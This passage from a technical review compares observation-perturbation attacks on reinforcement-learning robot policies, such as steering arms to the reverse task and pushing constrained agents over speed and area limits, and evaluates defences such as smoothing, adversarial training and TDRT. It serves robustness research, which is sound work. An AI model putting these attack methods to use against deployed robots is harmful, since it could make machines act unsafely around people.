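| Handle-press-side | 4,546 | 1,865 | 1,994 | 4,726 | 4,625 | 4,631 | 100% |
| Handle-pull-side | 4,442 | 1,426 | 2,198 | 2,065 | 3,617 | 4,268 | 100% |
| Door-lock | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 763 | 1,937 | 2,043 | 50% |
| Door-unlock | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,295 | 3,421 | 3,336 | 64% |

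Averaged over the ten tasks, BIA and SA-RL both have a success rate of 58%, compared with 39% for PA-AD and 11% for targeted PGD. BIA does not use the reward function that SA-RL learns from, but it takes longer to train (6.2 hours against 4.3).

Targeted PGD probably performed poorly partly because of how Yamabe and colleagues set it up. It takes 30 steps, each one-thirtieth of the budget, so a reading can reach the edge of the budget only if it moves in the same direction at nearly every step. The setup can't be the whole explanation, because even with a much larger budget, targeted PGD did worse than BIA on some tasks. The more basic problem is that it searches for each false state separately and ignores where the resulting action leads.

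None of the six attacks ever got an arm to open a drawer, and BIA got one to open a window in only 12% of episodes. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the victim's normal behaviour in these tasks is too far from the behaviour the attacker wants. This is plausible because an attacker can only induce actions that the victim would take in response to some observation within the attack budget. A different attack might still succeed.

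An attack can earn reward without succeeding, because Meta-World's reward functions also reward partial progress, such as moving towards the handle of a drawer. The drawer attack earned 1,556, about a third of what a success would earn, but the drawer never opened. On faucet-open, BIA collects two-thirds of the target policy's reward but succeeds in only 12% of episodes. Yamabe and colleagues report success rates only for ordinary arms, so attacks on the hardened ones can only be judged by reward.

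### Six defences and what the attacker still gets

The next table gives, for each kind of arm, the highest attack reward that any of the six attacks achieved. A lower reward means the arm is more robust. PPO is the ordinary arm. RAD, from *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trains an agent to lose as little reward as possible to an attack. Its code was not public, so Yamabe and colleagues wrote their own version. TDRT is the defence they developed, a variant of SA-PPO.

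| Attacker's task | PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window-close | 4,505 | 4,378 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Window-open | 566 | 586 | 671 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| Drawer-close | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Drawer-open | 1,607 | 1,158 | 954 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
| Faucet-close | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
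| Faucet-open | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,832 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Handle-press-side | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 4,067 |
| Handle-pull-side | 4,268 | 534 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 30 |
| Door-lock | 2,043 | 1,020 | 992 | 712 | 562 | 482 | 487 |
| Door-unlock | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 712 |
| Average | 3,234 | 2,860 | 2,501 | 2,349 | 1,687 | 765 | 1,500 |
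| Average clean reward | 4,545 | 4,543 | 4,082 | 4,312 | 3,467 | 3,510 | 4,244 |

Each row is named after the attacker's task, which is the reverse of what the arm learned. Clean rewards are also listed under the attacker's task. The SA-PPO arm with a clean reward of 2,299 in the door-lock row learned to unlock doors, and the one with 2,017 in the door-unlock row learned to lock them.

The figures above come from the full results for every attack. In 8 of the 70 cells, the summary in Yamabe and colleagues' main text gives a lower figure than the highest one in their full results. Most of the gaps are small. The two exceptions are PA-ATLA on faucet-open, where the summary gives 2,358 instead of 2,832, and TDRT on handle-press-side, where it gives 1,928 although the SA-RL attack reached 4,067.

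The attacker earns more reward against the ATLA arm than against the ordinary arm on four of the ten tasks. The differences on window-open and drawer-close are too small to be meaningful, but the attack reward is about 700 higher on faucet-close and about 1,350 higher on faucet-open. On handle-pull-side, however, ATLA cuts the attack reward from 4,268 to 534 without lowering the clean reward, and on door-lock it halves the attack reward. Over all ten tasks, ATLA reduces the attack reward by 12%.

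ATLA gives less protection here than might be expected, given that it trains arms to keep their reward under attack and an arm that closes a window it should open loses most of its reward. An attacker that aims only to lower the reward can do so by making the arm miss the handle, and ATLA arms have presumably trained against that kind of interference rather than against being made to close the window.

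Yamabe and colleagues' experiment shows that the protection from ATLA and PA-ATLA, which both train against reward-minimising attackers, transfers poorly to targeted attackers. This is narrower than the claim in their conference slides, where they call adversarial training "ineffective here". No agent in the comparison had trained against a targeted attacker, whether BIA or RAT, so it remains open whether adversarial training works when the training attacker is also targeted. The researchers write that nobody had yet proposed a defence against such attacks, but they cite the RAT paper, which contains RAT-ATLA and RAT-WocaR.

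How Yamabe and colleagues chose their arms may also have put adversarial training at a disadvantage. For each method, they tried several training settings and kept the arm with the highest clean reward, which could favour settings under which the hardening changed little. The ATLA arms' average clean reward is within two points of the ordinary arms'. The study also seems to use only one arm per method and task, and arms trained by the same method can differ a lot.

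The advantage of smoothing is too large for such doubts to explain. SA-PPO reduces the average attack reward from 3,234 to 765. Some of that reduction occurs because the SA-PPO arm is less capable. In the drawer-close row and the two door rows, it earns only about half the ordinary arm's clean reward. In the other seven rows, it earns 89% of the ordinary arm's clean reward, and the average attack reward still falls from 3,159 to 911. ATLA's average attack reward in those seven rows is 2,778.

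WocaR's results are consistent with this pattern. It smooths less where a wrong action lowers reward only slightly. Its attack reward is about twice SA-PPO's, and its clean reward is no better.

### When the attacker fails to learn

The strongest attack varies from arm to arm. BIA achieved the highest attack reward on five of the ten ordinary arms and never did worse than random noise on any of the ten. Against the 20 arms hardened with SA-PPO or TDRT, both versions of BIA did worse than random noise 12 times. For the SA-PPO arm in the faucet-open row, the attack reward was 1,582 under random noise and 1,763 under SA-RL, but only 258 under BIA.

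A learned attacker could produce noise, so one that does worse than noise hasn't found the most damaging false states. BIA did affect the arm in this case, because an attacker that did nothing would not have lowered the attack reward that far. It must have steered the arm into behaviour that accomplished neither the arm's own task nor the attacker's.

Yamabe and colleagues write that BIA's training may fail or collapse when the victim is robust, and the attacker's reward suggests how. If nothing the attacker tries brings the victim's behaviour close to the demonstrations, the discriminator classifies every step with near certainty. $D$ then stays close to 1 and the attacker receives almost no reward whatever it does, so it can't learn which false states are slightly better than others. SA-RL with the true reward still gets useful guidance in this situation, because moving the arm a little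 closer to the handle slightly increases the reward.

So the harder a victim is to steer, the less BIA learns, and the more robust the victim looks. A tester using only BIA would have measured an attack reward of 258 on that faucet arm, about a seventh of what SA-RL achieved. Comparing every trained attacker with random noise takes almost no extra compute and would have caught this failure.

Checking that a learned attack beats random noise would not catch every failure. Against the TDRT agent on the handle-press-side task, the attack rewards were 702 for noise, 1,215 for PA-AD, 1,799 and 1,928 for the two versions of BIA, and 4,067 for SA-RL. All four learned attacks beat noise, but three of them missed most of the weakness that SA-RL found. Against the SA-PPO agent on the same task, SA-RL reached only 1,051 and BIA 1,888. Either that agent is much more robust, or SA-RL's training happened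 to go badly there.

Every figure in the matrix, including those for the ordinary arms, is only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve. On faucet-open, SA-RL earned 1,448 against the ordinary arm, barely more than noise did, and 3,952 against the ATLA arm. ATLA may have made the arm easier to steer, or SA-RL may have failed to learn on the ordinary one. The evidence against ATLA is stronger on faucet-close, where all six attacks earned more against the ATLA arm than against the ordinary one.

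### A limit on the attacker's gain for any target

Adversarial training requires an attacker to train against, so the defender has to guess what the real attacker will want. Smoothing is appealing because it requires no such guess. In the limiting case, a smoothed policy would choose the same actions whatever it observed, and no attacker could change them.

Yamabe and colleagues make this precise. Let $\delta_t$ be the average KL divergence, at step $t$, between what the victim would do on seeing the true state and what it does on seeing the false one:

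$$\delta_t=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu(\cdot|s)\big)\big].$$

Here $d^t_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the victim reaches by step $t$ without an attack. Let $\bar R$ be the most the attacker can earn in one step. Their theorem is

$$\left(\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi\circ\nu}[R_{\text{tgt}}]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[R_{\text{tgt}}]}{\sqrt2\,\bar R}\right)^{2}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t,$$

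where the expectations are discounted averages per step. The target appears on the right only through the divergences that the attacker causes, and a defender can limit those in advance for every attacker at once.

The proof goes from rewards to behaviour and from behaviour to single actions. The attacker's gain can't exceed $\bar R$ times the change in how often the victim is found in each state taking each action. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, bounds that change by the KL divergence between the two sets of visits. The divergence between the visits at step $t$ is in turn at most the sum of the action divergences up to then, $\delta_0+\dots+\delta_t$. Weighting the steps by the discount factor gives

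$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{j\le t}\delta_j=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\delta_j .$$

This is the theorem's right-hand side without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the result is stronger than the theorem requires. The published proof mistakenly introduces an extra $\gamma$ at one step and ends with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, which doesn't match the theorem. The theorem still holds, because both factors are larger than 1.

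Like the earlier bound for reward-minimising attacks, this one can justify smoothing but can't certify an agent. If rewards are never negative, the attacker's gain is at most $\bar R$, and the left-hand side is at most 0.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and the same divergence $\delta$ at every step, the tighter version of the right-hand side is $100\,\delta$, so the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below 0.005. An attacker who can shift the victim's average action by a tenth of its standard deviation already makes the bound uninformative, and with the published factor a hundredth is enough.

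The sum over steps also means that small divergences add up, as they do for the agent on the line. Suppose its sharp threshold at 0.5 becomes gradual, so that its probability of stepping right falls evenly from 1 at position 0.4 to 0 at 0.6. An attacker who subtracts 0.1 from every reading still draws the agent towards 0.6, where it reads 0.5 and is equally likely to step either way. Starting from 0.5, the agent covers about two-thirds of that distance in 10 steps. If the probability falls only from 0.75 at position 0 to 0.25 at position 1, the same shift takes about 100 steps. The smoother agent ends up in the same place on average, but later. It also strays about three times as far from 0.5 when nobody attacks, because it corrects itself more weakly. For an arm that has a limited number of steps to finish a task, the delay may matter more than the loss of control.

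Smoothing also adds relatively little training time. On the window-close task, training took 2.2 hours for an ordinary arm, 3.8 for SA-PPO and 7.8 for ATLA. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prefer methods that add a term to the training loss because these avoid the extra computation of collecting more episodes under attack.

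### Why early steps count more

In the theorem, $\gamma^t$ gives early divergences the most weight. Yamabe and colleagues build this into the training of TDRT, which stands for time-discounted robust training:

$$\min_\pi\;-J(\pi)+\lambda\max_\nu\sum_{s_t\in\mathcal B}\gamma^t D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu(\cdot|s_t)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is a batch of visited states, each stored with the step at which the victim reached it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum. Without the factor $\gamma^t$, this is essentially SA-PPO. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a state visited at step 100 counts 37% as much as the first one, and one visited at step 250 counts 8% as much. This weighting is meant to keep the arm hard to steer early on but let it react quickly later, so that it loses less of its clean reward.

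Discounting, which makes late rewards worth less, only partly explains why early steps get more weight. The proof builds on a theorem from *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023), which studies how far a robot trained on demonstrations drifts from its teacher over $H$ steps. The theorem's bound has no discount factor, but it weights the divergence at step $t$ by $H-t$, the number of steps still to come, because an early mistake can change everything after it. These weights fall linearly, so halfway through a 500-step episode the weight is still 50% of its initial value, against 8% for TDRT.

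The steep decline in TDRT's weights depends on discounting, and so on an assumption about the attacker. An attacker may care only about what the victim does at one late step. For example, Yamabe and colleagues' slides describe an attacker who wants a self-driving car to have an accident at a chosen place and time. For such an attacker, the bound is the undiscounted sum $\delta_0+\dots+\delta_t$, which counts the last step before the accident as much as the first. If the attacker plans the accident for step 400, TDRT gives states at that step less than 2% of the initial weight.

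Giving early steps more weight is a general property of smoothing bounds, although Yamabe and colleagues call the importance of early steps an insight unique to behaviour-targeted attacks. Andam and colleagues derive the same weighting for ordinary loss of reward. They restate the SA-PPO bound, replacing the maximum over all states with an average over the states the agent visits, in which later visits are discounted. They also correct the bound's constant, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the correction only raises it from about 19,800 to 20,000 times the largest reward. SA-PPO could therefore have used early weighting against reward-minimising attackers from the start.

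The TDRT policy doesn't receive the time step as an input, so it can't treat the same state differently early and late in an episode. The weighting only determines which states get the most smoothing. That makes sense for a robot arm, which approaches the object first and handles it afterwards. But a running robot passes through much the same postures at step 50 and step 500, so discounting should do little more than weaken the smoothing overall.

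### Does TDRT keep the arm's performance?

Yamabe and colleagues report that TDRT's clean reward is on average 28.2% higher than SA-PPO's, with similar robustness. That average depends heavily on a few tasks. The ten gains range from 1.0% to 96.5%, with a median of 13%.

The gain of 96.5% comes from the drawer-close row. Under attack, the TDRT arm in that row earns 4,860 on the attacker's task, almost exactly what an arm trained to close drawers earns. The SA-PPO arm resists the attack but is bad at opening drawers, whereas the TDRT arm is good at opening them but can be controlled completely by an attacker. The gain in clean reward does not show which failure is preferable. The 33.9% gain in the handle-press-side row has the same flaw, since SA-RL reached 4,067 there. In the other eight rows, where the two methods are about equally robust, the median gain is just under 10%.

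On drawer-close, the attacked arm collects a reward of 4,860 out of a possible 4,868 or so. To do that, it must close the drawer almost at once, during the steps that TDRT smooths most, so late attacks don't explain the failure on this task. Perhaps the attack quickly takes the arm to places that it normally reaches only late in an episode, and that TDRT has therefore hardly smoothed.

Comparing the two methods at the same $\lambda$ also confuses when they smooth with how much they smooth. In an episode of 500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, TDRT's weights add up to about 99 and SA-PPO's to 500. With less smoothing, SA-PPO might have kept more clean reward. Yamabe and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on four tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. Each cell gives the clean reward followed by the highest attack reward.

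| Attacker's task | SA-PPO, λ = 0.1 | SA-PPO, λ = 0.2 | SA-PPO, λ = 0.3 | TDRT, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window-close | 4,324 / 987 | 4,218 / 472 | 4,367 / 485 | 4,412 / 482 |
| Window-open | 4,219 / 253 | 4,198 / 284 | 4,092 / 272 | 4,383 / 254 |
| Drawer-close | 4,129 / 4,809 | 2,183 / 5 | 2,156 / 4 | 4,237 / 4,860 |
| Drawer-open | 4,801 / 823 | 4,766 / 670 | 4,161 / 403 | 4,802 / 378 |

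TDRT's clean reward is 1% higher on window-close, 4% higher on window-open and 15% higher on drawer-open than that of the best-performing SA-PPO arm with similar robustness. Early weighting seems to help, but by much less than 28%. On drawer-close, the TDRT arm looks the same as an SA-PPO arm with too little smoothing. TDRT didn't become robust there at any strength up to 0.5, whereas SA-PPO went from complete failure to complete protection between 0.1 and 0.2 and lost half its clean reward as it did so.

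A jump like that makes $\lambda$ hard to set in advance. Andam and colleagues propose adjusting it during training, raising it whenever the agent's estimated reward under the worst attack falls below a chosen limit. A defender facing targeted attacks would need a similar estimate of the attacker's gain.

### Walking robots and camera images

On the MuJoCo robots, Yamabe and colleagues used a target policy trained on the negative of the victim's reward, which makes the attack close to one that minimises reward. The table gives the victim's reward on its own task, so higher is better here.

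| Robot | PPO, clean / attacked | SA-PPO, clean / attacked | TDRT, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,720 / 850 | 4,268 / 3,318 | 4,612 / 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,680 / 160 | 2,963 / 2,826 | 3,577 / 2,981 |
| Hopper | 3,290 / 820 | 3,198 / 1,579 | 3,214 / 1,345 |

Both kinds of smoothing help a lot on Ant and HalfCheetah, but less on Hopper, where the agent still loses more than half its reward. TDRT's clean reward is 21% higher than SA-PPO's on HalfCheetah, 8% higher on Ant and about the same on Hopper. Since these robots repeat the same movements throughout an episode, SA-PPO might have done equally well with a smaller $\lambda$, but the comparison doesn't include that setting.

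In another set of tests, the victims navigate small grid mazes. Yamabe and colleagues stopped training these agents early so that they were mediocre, and the attacker tried to make them imitate an excellent policy. When the agents read their position as coordinates, all the learned attackers came close to achieving this. On the smaller maze, an ordinary agent scored 0.44 without an attack and between 0.89 and 0.94 under attack, while the target policy scored 0.96. In a separate comparison on mazes with coordinates, TDRT and SA-PPO did not clearly differ.

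The outcome changed when the agents saw the maze as a colour image. With a budget of 3 brightness levels out of 255, the rewards on the smaller maze were as follows.

| Agent | No attack | SA-RL | BIA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| TDRT | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

SA-RL and BIA have to choose a change for every pixel, and they learned little. PA-AD uses the victim's weights to find the pixel changes, and it made the ordinary agent play almost as well as the target policy. It also moved the TDRT agent more than a quarter of the way towards the target. The TDRT agent did worse under SA-RL and BIA than under no attack, so someone who tested it with those two alone would have concluded that nobody could steer it towards the target.

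## Attackers that push an agent to break its safety limits

An attacker who wants a robot to do harm may only need to make it drive too fast or leave its permitted area, which doesn't require a demonstration of a particular behaviour. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) built two attackers to make agents break safety limits, trained agents against each, and tested every agent against both. One attacker directly increases safety violations. The other raises the victim's own reward, and on several tasks it caused more violations than the first.

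### Reward, cost and temptation

The victims learn by constrained reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a cost $c$ at each step as well as the reward $r$. The cost is usually 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Let $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ be the discounted reward and cost that policy $\pi$ can expect. The agent should solve

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\kappa,$$

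where $\kappa$ is the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm behind most of the experiments, trains the agent to maximise $V_r^\pi-\lambda(V_c^\pi-\kappa)$. The price $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the Run tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for moving fast along a corridor and receives a separate penalty for exceeding a speed limit or leaving the corridor. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. In both, the robot can earn more reward by breaking the rules. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the safety limit. Every tempting policy must therefore break the limit, because no policy within it can earn more than the best one.

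This is why raising the victim's reward can be an attack. Suppose a car keeps to 1.4 metres per second where the limit is 1.5. If an attacker subtracts 0.2 from its speed reading, the car will drive at 1.6. It covers more ground and earns more reward, but it breaks the speed limit at every step.

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers are

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}=\arg\max_\nu V_c^{\pi\circ\nu},\qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}=\arg\max_\nu V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}.$$

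If the victim is optimal and the budget is large enough for $\nu_{\text{MR}}$ to raise its reward, the attacked victim must exceed the cost limit. An alarm triggered by a drop in reward would not detect this attack. Liu and colleagues argue that such an alarm is realistic because speed and progress are easy to measure, while a safety signal may appear only when the robot hits something.

### What the theorems promise

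Liu and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem sits exactly on its cost limit. Suppose the limit is 5, the supposed optimum has a cost of 3, and a tempting policy has a cost of 13. An agent that follows the tempting policy in a randomly chosen fifth of its episodes, and the supposed optimum in the rest, has an average cost of 5 and earns more reward, so the supposed optimum wasn't optimal. The proof requires that the agent can choose between policies at random at the start of each episode. Trained agents are more cautious. With a limit of 5, the ordinary agents had average costs below 1.4 on four of the six tasks, so an attack has to raise their costs considerably to break the limit.

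Another theorem limits the damage for a victim that keeps to $\kappa$ without an attack. Let $d$ be the most that any permitted false state can shift the victim's action distribution, $C_m$ the highest cost of a step, and $p$ the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. Then

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le\kappa+2dC_m\Big(\frac1{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

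Like the earlier smoothing bounds, this one supports smoothing in principle but is far too loose to certify an agent. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, it is informative only if $d$ is below about 0.1%. Liu and colleagues also conclude from their bounds that a safe agent should keep its distance from unsafe states. This advice is sensible, but the formula barely supports it, because $p$ is at most 1 and appears alongside a term of 199.

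The most useful result for hardening is that an agent that stays within its safety limit under the exact maximum-cost attacker also stays within it under every attacker with the same budget. The corresponding result for the maximum-reward attacker is weaker because it rules out only tempting behaviour, which is unsafe but earns high reward. An agent can also be unsafe while earning little.

The experiments use approximations of both attackers. At each step, gradient ascent through the victim's network looks for

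$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

with $Q^\pi$ a trained estimate of future cost or future reward. This estimate assumes that the victim will see the truth from the next step on, so the attacker doesn't plan for a whole episode of interference. The guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Ordinary safe agents under attack

The table gives reward followed by cost for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agents, averaged over 50 episodes for each of five training runs. The "lowest reward" attack tries to minimise reward, and MAD pushes the action as far as possible from the normal one. Liu and colleagues did not report results for the lowest-reward attack on two of the tasks.

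| Task | Budget | No attack | Lowest reward | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561 / 0.2 | 497 / 0.0 | 501 / 0.0 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346 / 0.0 | 265 / 0.0 | 351 / 48.3 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703 / 1.3 | 498 / 0.0 | 692 / 7.1 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447 / 1.3 | – | 181 / 4.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
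| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707 / 4.6 | – | 265 / 42.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187 / 4.5 | 68 / 1.2 | 178 / 4.9 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

A tester who used only the reward-minimising attack would have concluded that these agents are safe, because that attack slowed them down and so kept them within the speed limits. Under the two new attacks, the car on Car-Run had a safety cost of 184 in 200 steps.

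The maximum-reward attack caused much higher costs than the maximum-cost attack on Ant-Run and Car-Circle. An exact maximum-cost attacker would have caused costs at least as high, so the approximate one falls short. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attack's strength depends on how accurate the learned estimates are. The agent receives reward at every step but incurs cost only when it violates a safety limit, which may make future reward easier to estimate.

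On Drone-Circle, plain MAD caused the highest total cost, but that measure is misleading if the attack also ends the episode early. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* describes this effect on the same task. As the attack budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, violations per step nearly tripled, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

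The maximum-reward attack is also less stealthy than its name suggests. It lowered reward by 34% on Car-Circle and by 83% on Drone-Circle, which any alarm for low reward would catch. On Car-Run, it raised reward by 64 points, when the standard deviation without an attack was about 1. Liu and colleagues count only a fall in reward as suspicious because it is hard to say in advance when performance is too good, but the small standard deviation on Car-Run would have made an upper limit easy to set.

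Still, an attack can make an agent much less safe with little change in its reward. In a driving simulator, the attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.9, while reward fell only from 257 to 247. In a physical test from the same paper, a small wheeled robot left its track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of five runs under random noise of the same budget. The attacker altered the encoded camera image inside the computer, not the scene in front of the camera.

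### Which training protects against which attack

For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues alternated between updating the agent and the attacker, as in ATLA. But their attacker computes its false states directly from the agent's current policy and the latest estimates of future reward and cost, so it has no network to train and adapts to the changed agent at once. They started with a small budget and increased it, because a strong attacker early in training can stop the agent from learning its task.

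The table below gives each hardened agent's clean reward, the change from the ordinary agent's reward, and the hardened agent's cost under four attacks. Training and test budgets are equal.

| Task | Trained against | Clean reward | Random noise | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | Maximum cost | 506 (−10%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Maximum reward | 498 (−11%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
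| Drone-Run | Maximum cost | 263 (−24%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| | Maximum reward | 226 (−35%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | Maximum cost | 615 (−12%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| | Maximum reward | 596 (−15%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | Maximum cost | 270 (−40%) | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| | Maximum reward | 275 (−39%) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | Maximum cost | 310 (−56%) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
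| | Maximum reward | 358 (−49%) | 0.0 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | Maximum cost | 122 (−35%) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| | Maximum reward | 123 (−34%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Both kinds of training help a lot, even against the attack they didn't use. Agents trained against the maximum-cost attack stay within the limit of 5 on all six tasks under that attack, but exceed it on five of the six under the maximum-reward attack. By the theorem, this couldn't happen if the training attacker were exact. A designer who relied on the guarantee would have certified agents that another attack with the same budget can push over the limit.

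Training against the maximum-reward attack transfers better than training against the maximum-cost attack. Averaged over the tasks, agents trained against maximum reward have a cost of 2.6 under that attack and 3.2 under the maximum-cost attack. Agents trained against maximum cost have a cost of 1.6 under their own attack but 8.0 under the maximum-reward attack. Neither kind of training protects against every attack. On Drone-Circle, the cruder MAD attack raises the reward-trained drone's cost to 12.3, well above what either of the stronger attacks achieves. This breach of the safety limit doesn't show in Liu and colleagues' average over five attacks, which is 3.7 for this agent.

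The average loss of clean reward is about 30% for both. In the Run tasks, reward mostly reflects speed. The car trained against maximum cost earns 506 without an attack and 553 under the maximum-cost attack, still less than the 561 that an ordinary car earns while driving legally. This suggests that the hardened car gives up some reward by driving slowly enough to stay legal even when the attacker speeds it up. Such a safety margin should work against many kinds of attack, but an attacker with a larger budget can use it up.

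How much reward the agent gives up for the margin also depends on the learning algorithm. With FOCOPS, another constrained method, training against the maximum-reward attack left the clean reward on Car-Circle unchanged at about 305 and reduced the cost under that attack from 49 to 0.8. However, the ordinary FOCOPS agent earned much less reward than the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent.

Policy smoothing, which worked best against imitation attacks, did badly here. Smoothed agents kept most of their clean reward on every task, but their cost stayed below 20 under both new attacks only on Car-Run. On Car-Circle, it reached 126 under the maximum-cost attack. Liu and colleagues also tried smoothing with false states that their own attackers had found, and some of these agents never learned the task. They explain that such false states often resemble the situations where the agent earns the most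 reward, so the penalty trains the agent to act in those situations as it would in less rewarding ones.

Adversarial training of this kind also means attacking a robot while it gathers data, which may be dangerous outside a simulator. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs only data from unattacked agents.

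### What happened when others attacked the hardened agents

Work from 2026 confirms that ordinary constrained agents are easy to push over their limits, but casts doubt on how far hardening protects agents. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* tests the hardened agents that Liu's group released. The attacker uses recordings of safe behaviour and practice in a copy of the task to learn a substitute policy, a model that predicts the next state, and a score that rises as a state looks less like the safe recordings. It then searches for the false observation that would lead the substitute to the highest-scoring state, and shows that observation to the real victim. The table gives the victim's cost at a budget of 0.10.

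| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Against maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Smoothing, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | – |

Every smoothed agent did better than every adversarially trained one, which reverses Liu and colleagues' ranking. The missing figure is for an agent that had hardly learned the task. But smoothing lowered clean reward on Drone-Run from 1,137 to 553.

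The attack budget explains much of why adversarial training failed. It is twice the budget Liu and colleagues report for training on Car-Circle and four times the one they report for the drones, so a margin sized for the smaller attack would no longer be enough. The table doesn't show how much of the failure came from the budget and how much from the change of method. The Drone-Run column should be read with more caution, because random noise alone gave the ordinary drone a cost of 129. The attack's 65.6 therefore understates how vulnerable that drone was, and the higher figures below it don't prove that hardening made the drones more vulnerable.

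The good results for smoothing are also doubtful. With maximum-cost smoothing on Car-Circle, the new attack reaches a cost of only 0.8, or 7.5 when it uses the victim's gradients. Liu and colleagues measured 91 for the same method under their maximum-cost attack, at half the budget. The released agent may be unusually good, since the test covers only one agent per cell, or the new attack may miss weaknesses that the older one finds. Results for some cars trained with FOCOPS also suggest that the new attack misses weaknesses. They had zero cost under it at a budget of 0.10, whereas the ordinary FOCOPS cars in Liu and colleagues' tests had costs of 25 and 27 at 0.05. Running the two older attacks on the released smoothed agents would show which explanation is right.

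In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained agents against a maximum-cost attack. Under that attack, these agents had the lowest cost of the methods compared on all four tasks, from 0.4 to 8.6. The researchers then tried an attacker that seeks both low reward and high cost, and limits how abruptly its changes vary between steps. The cost rose to 25 for a rolling ball on the Circle task and 29 on the Run task, but stayed below 3 for the car.

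Their defence, TCRL, estimates the worst-case cost without training an attacker, much as WocaR does for reward. Under the new attacker, TCRL's cost was below 4 on every task, but under the maximum-cost attack it did worse on all four tasks than agents trained against that attack. The low costs under the new attacker may partly reflect a failed attack. Part of the attacker's aim was to lower TCRL's reward, but it raised the reward on every task compared with unaltered observations, from 760 to 900 on Car-Run.

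## Training against attackers of several kinds and strengths

Several hardened agents in the safety tests exceeded their cost limit when a later attack had a different aim or a larger budget than the training attack. An obvious remedy is to vary the training attacker. Researchers have varied its strength from step to step, trained against several attackers at once, and given one agent several policies to choose from. They all scored their agents by reward or win rate, and none ran a targeted behaviour attack, though one group did vary its attackers' aims.

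### Matching the attack's strength to the state

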